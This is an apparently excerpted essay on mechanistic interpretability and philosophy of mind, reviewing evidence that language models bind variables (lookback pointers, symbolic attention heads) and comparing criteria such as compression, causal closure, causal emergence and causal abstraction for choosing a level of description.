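In a computer, a pointer is a stored address that tells a program where to find a value. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3-70B-Instruct (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025). They also studied a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds.

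According to their account, the model first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It answers in two steps:

1. It uses the marks of the character and container in the question to find the mark of the right drink.
2. It uses that mark as a pointer to find the drink's name.

The most convincing test copied the activations at the final token from one story into another. In the source story, the correct answer was tea, which was the first drink mentioned. The other story mentioned beer and then coffee, and its correct answer was coffee. If the copied activations held the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If they held a pointer to the first drink, it should output "beer", which was not the correct answer to either story.

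The model output "beer" when the copied activations came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they came from after layer 56, so it seems to look up the name between layers 52 and 56. An investigator who was just reading structure into the activations would have had no reason to expect "beer". The experiments used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds on short, regular stories but do not explain its mistakes.

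### Variables for abstract rules

Binding Alice to France does not require an abstract variable that could stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such variables using sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat pen cat" and "sun map sun", for example, "hat cup" should continue with "hat". Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time with randomly chosen tokens. The researchers found three groups of attention heads that divide up the work:

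- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the tokens in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the pattern of As and Bs to predict which variable comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the token that the variable stands for in the current example.

To separate variables from tokens, the researchers swapped activations between pairs of prompts in which the same token stood for variable A in one and variable B in the other. This changed the model's preferred answer as the account predicts. When they disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to get the same result.

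The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason. Content affects human reasoning too, so the presence of some token information is not a good reason to deny that a system has variables.

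### When the variables fail to appear

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on the ABA and ABB task to find out when such variables develop. They estimated the difference between the activations for an A and for a B, then used it to switch one to the other. The "flip rate", which is how often this makes the network follow the opposite rule, was near 0% after training on 200 different examples and 100% after training on 100,000.

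The networks with few examples had not learned the task properly, but others learned it without variables. In one set of experiments, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests, yet the flip rate was near zero. When the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens could no longer do the task. These networks had learned which tokens belonged in which role, so they lacked role-filler independence, one of the properties on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' list. Networks trained on much larger vocabularies passed the reversed test.

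With 100 tokens and no fixed roles, more varied rules also raised the flip rate, from 5% for networks trained on two rules to 95% for networks trained on ten. Much longer training eventually raised it too. A simple network without attention reached 100%, which suggests that varied data matter more than the transformer's design. Like Llama3-70B, these small networks had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule differently.

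Larger models also seem to combine general binding with less general methods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well near the beginning and end of a text but was unreliable in the middle. The models compensated by also using the content of the bound words and direct pointers to the answer. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a more orderly scheme for texts that give several facts about each person. Two to five dimensions could hold a grid with a cell for each combination of person and relation, and moving the activations into another cell changed the model's answer to match that cell.

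It is hard to dismiss the bindings as something analysts have imposed, because random vectors do not reverse the answers and the pointer experiment produced an answer that neither story would have given. The case for a full syntax is weaker, because most of these experiments used short lists of facts. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studied objects that change places between boxes, but with only one swap per text. To represent "Carl knows that Ann loves Bob", a system has to use a whole proposition as a filler, and a language of thought should allow such nesting to any reasonable depth. A better test of whether the same rule applies throughout would be to swap Ann and Bob inside sentences with more and more layers, using names and combinations absent from the analyst's fitting data.

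These results also soften the dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed. If a network only approximates a symbolic system, neither the symbolic description nor the description of the network is redundant, because the first will predict most of the network's answers but explaining its errors will require the second.

### From propositions to attitudes

Recovering "Ann loves Bob" from a network's activations does not show whether the network treats it as true, as something to bring about, or as a line in a story. Philosophers call states such as believing or wanting that something is the case propositional attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreting AI systems in terms of these attitudes is important because this is the main way we explain what people do. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records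 all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. He assesses probes, sparse autoencoders and models' written reasoning as possible methods, along with philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content.

Evidence of binding is not enough to show what a model itself treats as true. The drinks experiments, for example, show how a model keeps track of what a character believes. Feng and Steinhardt do write that a model "believes" a text, but they explain that they mean only that it answers questions in accordance with the text.

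Interventions could help tell attitudes apart. Suppose an AI agent has a state that represents the proposition that the door is locked. If the state works like a belief, switching it on while the door is open should make the agent look for a key when it wants to leave and stop worrying about burglars when it wants to stay. If the state works like a desire, switching it on should make the agent lock the door.

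## What makes one level of description better than another?

When a state makes an AI agent lock the door, an investigator can describe that state as a desire, a pattern of activations or a set of voltages, and these descriptions may all be true. To claim that the agent really runs a virtual machine with desires in it, the investigator needs a reason to prefer the description that uses desires. The main candidate reasons are that a description is short, that its variables can be used to predict their own future values without lower-level information, that it identifies strong causes, or that it explains what someone wants to know.

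### Short descriptions

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. He illustrated this with pictures of stripes in which some dots were the wrong colour. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, each black or white, so that a full list takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots break the pattern, we might describe the stripes in 30 bits and the 90 exceptions in another 418, which saves about half. If half the dots break the pattern, the exceptions alone take about 895 bits, and adding the 30 bits for the stripes makes the description longer than the full list.

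Dennett also imagined a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Someone could predict the computer perfectly but very slowly by calculating every cell, or quickly predict most of its moves correctly by asking what a good chess player would do. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, and that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

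For a virtual machine, we also have to consider the complexity of the mapping from physical states to abstract ones. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, treats an interpretation as a pair of functions, one from physical states to states of the abstract machine and the other from the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. Among interpretations that get the counterfactuals right, he prefers the simplest, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the interpretation. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* explains that he judges this length relative to the complexity of the machine and treats implementation as a matter of degree.

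Suppose a 300-bit program describes the order in which a chip steps through its states, and the mapping from voltages to the program's variables takes 40 bits. The chip could also be described as a clock that alternates between "tick" and "tock", with a program of only 20 bits. But deciding whether a given state counts as "tick" requires computing how many steps lead to it, so the clock's mapping must contain the 300-bit program in some form.

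| Proposed machine | Program | Mapping | Total | Mapping divided by program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock | 20 bits | 380 bits | 400 bits | 19 |
| Longer program | 300 bits | 40 bits | 340 bits | 0.13 |

The clock has the simpler program but does worse on both the total and the ratio. The ratio is useful because without it a single-state machine would be hard to beat, since nothing is simpler than giving every physical state the same label.

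These lengths depend on the programming language. If a language had a built-in instruction for the clock's mapping, the 380 bits might shrink to 2, and the clock would be better on both the total and the ratio. Changing the language can increase any length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages. A translator of 2,000 bits makes little difference when the mappings differ by millions of bits, but it can easily reverse a comparison as close as this one. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general. An investigator can show that a short mapping exists by finding one, but usually can't prove that there is none.

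### Groups that predict themselves

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current state, with fixed probabilities. Suppose states A1 and A2 form group A, and the remaining states form group B. The system moves to group B with probability 0.3 from either A1 or A2, and to group A with probability 0.2 from every state in B. A1 and A2 may differ in other ways, for example if the system tends to stay in A1 but tends to move from A2 to A1. But for predicting the next group, knowing the current group is as good as knowing the exact state. Mathematicians call this grouping an exact lumping.

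If A2's probability of moving to B is changed to 50%, the chance of moving from group A to group B is 30% or 50%, depending on the exact state, so knowing the current group is no longer enough to give the probability of the next group.

An observer who records only the groups might not notice that A1 and A2 behave differently. Suppose that whenever the system is in group A, it is equally likely to be in A1 or A2, whatever groups it visited before. The observer will find that the system moves from A to B 40% of the time, and that knowing the earlier groups doesn't improve the prediction. But an experimenter who puts the system in A1 will find that it moves to B 30% of the time, and one who puts it in A2 will find that it does so 50% of the time. This is a weak lumping, which holds only for certain starting conditions. The original example was a strong lumping, and whether a strong lumping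 holds depends only on the transition probabilities.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, build a theory of software-like levels on this idea. When a computer runs the command "c = a + b", the value of c depends on a and b but not on the details of the electrons that carry them. To test whether a level has this independence, Rosas and colleagues construct two minimal machines that predict the level's future, one using only the level's own history and the other using the full microscopic history. If the two machines have the same states, the level is causally closed, meaning that it contains every distinction relevant to its future.

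Causal closure is provably equivalent to informational closure, which means that microscopic details add nothing to predictions of the level's future. For levels defined by grouping the system's current states, both imply computational closure, meaning that the level's machine can be obtained by merging states of the microscopic machine. The reverse does not hold, because a weak lumping can be computationally closed even though microscopic details would improve the predictions.

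One of their examples is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each unit is either 1 or −1 and the connection weights store a few patterns. If the current activity agrees with a stored pattern at 80 of 100 units and disagrees at 20, its overlap with that pattern is (80 − 20)/100, or 0.6. The current activity affects each unit's input only through these overlaps. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible states, but if it stores three patterns, the three current overlaps predict the next three as well as the full state would. The overlaps therefore form a closed level that describes memory retrieval without mentioning individual units. However, the weights come from a formula, so the result doesn't show that training produces such levels.

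Closure is better at ruling out bad groupings than at choosing between good ones. The full microscopic description is always closed, and so is a single group that contains every state. Even pure noise counts as closed, because nothing in the rest of the system helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with noise by looking at its minimal machine, which has only one state and so performs no interesting computation. They recommend mapping the whole hierarchy of machines instead of selecting one level.

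Applying the theory requires good estimates of the transition probabilities, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the machines is difficult for large systems. If important variables are missing from the data, closure supports predictions but does not guarantee that they will hold under interventions. The test is also exact, so changing A2's probability from 0.3 to 0.301 makes it fail. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) allows small errors. It requires the groups to reproduce their own dynamics approximately, and each group to be a good enough substitute for the states it summarises.

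### Strong causes

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, objects that closure shows only that a level is a valid summary, not that it contributes anything. His theory of causal emergence, which he introduced with colleagues in 2013, compares the strength of causes at different levels. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this strength by effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what happens next. Effective information is the number of bits that the result reveals about which state the experimenter chose:

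effective information = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every successor is equally likely. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if the experiment produces every successor equally often overall.

In Hoel's example, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it is equally likely to move to each of those seven, and once in the eighth, it stays there. The result of an experiment reveals little about which of the seven states came before, so effective information is just over half a bit. If we merge the seven states into one, the system always stays in whichever of the two remaining states it is in, and effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel compares this to the way an error-correcting code overcomes noise in a telephone line.

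Causal emergence does not require noise, which matters for neural networks because they are usually deterministic. In a deterministic system of six AND gates, many detailed states have the same effect. Hoel found that grouping those states raised effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the measure can merge states with different effects. Their example has three states:

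| Current state | Moves to first | Moves to second | Moves to third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging the first two states raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the merged description is better under Hoel's original theory. But the first state is twice as likely as the second to move to the third, so an exact lumping would not merge them. It is also unclear what it means to put the system into the merged state. Hoel averages over the two original states with equal weight. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to testing how total cholesterol affects heart disease, where the result depends on the mixture of its two components because they have different effects.

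They also show that the preferred level can depend on how often we observe the system. In another three-state system, merging two states raises Hoel's effective information if we observe every step, but not if we observe every second step. The two states have the same chance of reaching the third in both cases, 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. The merged description therefore gives exact transition probabilities between its own states even when merging does not raise effective information.

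The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the experimenter's equal weighting of states. If we weight states by how often they occur, the average effective information is no higher for groups than for the states they contain. Comolatti and Hoel (2022) accept this in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, but report that emergence still appears in individual transitions and in other measures of causation.

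In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) agrees that the theory should not rely on equal weighting, though he still recommends it. He also drops the factor log₂ n from the measure, which leaves determinism minus degeneracy, a score between 0 and 1. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves to any member of its own block with equal probability. Effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there was no emergence under the old theory. The new score rises from one third for the eight states to 1 for the two blocks.

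The change also affects Eberhardt and Lee's examples. In the system where the old measure depended on the rate of observation, the new score favours merging at both rates. In the system shown in the table, it favours merging more strongly than before, by 0.68 to 0.43. Hoel also discards groupings that misrepresent the dynamics of the underlying states, which should exclude that merger. If so, his theory avoids the objection by using a version of the closure test.

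The revised theory now measures what each level adds to the levels below it instead of picking a single best level, so a computer's circuits, machine code and operating system could all contribute. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend this to every possible grouping of a system's states. In a system with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sinks, only five of the 52 possible groupings add anything. The intuitive division into source, cycle and sink adds the most.

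This calculation requires the complete table of transition probabilities, and the number of possible groupings grows extremely quickly with the number of states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and 20 states in over 50 trillion. A network of just 20 on–off units has more than a million states, so a search for its virtual machines would have to rely on shortcuts.

### The question someone wants answered

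Causal abstraction can also serve as a theory of what it means to implement an algorithm. In their account of computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after a suitable translation of the system's variables. They are inclined to allow any translation, so they accept that a network may implement a great many algorithms. But they think that not all of these algorithms explain what the network does.

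They illustrate the difference with an unusual circuit that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One variable records whether the first pair matches, and another records the final answer. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it, because the second pair matches exactly when the two variables agree. A translation can therefore turn the circuit into the ordinary algorithm, which compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. However, to make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, an experimenter has to fix the first variable and also rewrite the rule for the answer variable.

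Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the ordinary algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A translation tailored to the original shapes and faces might not predict this, even if it matched every answer so far.

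A slightly inaccurate description can be preferable to an exact one. Suppose a network follows the ordinary algorithm for checking whether two objects match, except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with that exception built in describes the network exactly. But under the simpler algorithm, we can say that the network has misrepresented the pair, and we may better predict what it will do with new objects.

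Pragmatists about levels go further and hold that the right description depends on the question. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for "the number", the answer might be 52 or one, depending on whether we count cards or packs. Once we know what to count, the answer is fixed. Curtis-Trudel argues that claims about computation are similarly relative to a way of labelling physical states, but can be false once the labels are given.

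For example, suppose a laptop takes four times as long to sort a list when the list doubles in length. Selection sort explains this, because its running time grows with the square of the length. Mergesort would have taken only a little over twice as long. But to explain why the output is in order, we only need to say that the laptop sorts lists, and naming the algorithm would add unnecessary detail.

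This view is reasonable, but it gives little help to an investigator who doesn't yet know which labels to try. It also needs some safeguard against choosing labels after seeing the results. The closure test can provide part of that safeguard once the question is fixed. Eberhardt and Lee point out that a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether a penalty will go left or right can use a coarse description of the kick, while someone who wants to predict the exact spot needs a much finer one. The goalkeeper's purpose determines which effect matters, but it is a matter of fact whether a description of the kick is detailed enough to predict that effect.

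### Would the criteria agree?

They can give different answers even for a very simple machine. Machine B, the sealed box that counts 1s modulo 4, has a lamp that shows only whether the count is odd or even. If we feed it only 1s, it cycles through its four states in a fixed order. We can describe it by the full count or just by whether the count is odd or even.

| Criterion | Full count | Odd or even |
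| --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the lamp's behaviour | Longer than necessary | Better |
| Closure | Passes | Passes |
| Effective information | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Hoel's revised score | 1 | 1, so it adds nothing |
| Causal abstraction | Passes | Passes |
| Explaining the lamp | More detail than necessary | Enough |
| Explaining a bell that rings on every fourth 1 | Enough | Not enough |

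Hoel's measures don't rate the odd-or-even level above the full count, because the full count is already perfectly deterministic and no two of its states lead to the same successor. That seems a poor reason to deny that the machine tracks whether the count is odd, since this is what controls the lamp. Strong causes may be a useful sign of a higher level in a noisy or redundant system, but a higher level can exist without them.

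Causal abstraction has produced the most results for trained networks, and it too can accept several levels at once. In the network that compared two pairs of objects, two models with different variables both fitted the first layer almost perfectly. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that locating such variables helps to predict a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might be given a price in Turkish lira.

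Researchers have also used compression less formally. The decompiler turned small transformers into short RASP programs and allowed some mismatches, so what it found is close to Dennett's real patterns. MIPS also selected for short programs. Neither method measured the full complexity of the mapping in Millhouse's sense.

The work closest to the closure approach found the predictive states of an artificial data source in transformers' activations. This showed that the networks represented the source's states, but not that those states formed a closed level of the network. The method of searching for a few factors through which all influence passes comes closer to testing for closure, but its results on a trained network were only suggestive.

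In 2020, Hoel and two colleagues measured effective information between the layers of small networks during training. They used it to track how the layers changed, not to choose between levels of description. Effective information gives equal weight to every state, but most combinations of activations never occur when a network processes ordinary inputs. If the measure were used to compare levels, a grouping could score well because of how the network behaves in states it never enters, a problem that is easy to miss in the small examples.

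Nobody appears to have applied all these criteria to the same trained network. The networks that learned modular addition would be a good place to start, because researchers have already described them at two levels, as using either a "clock" or a "pizza" algorithm and as using versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They are also small enough to test on every possible input.
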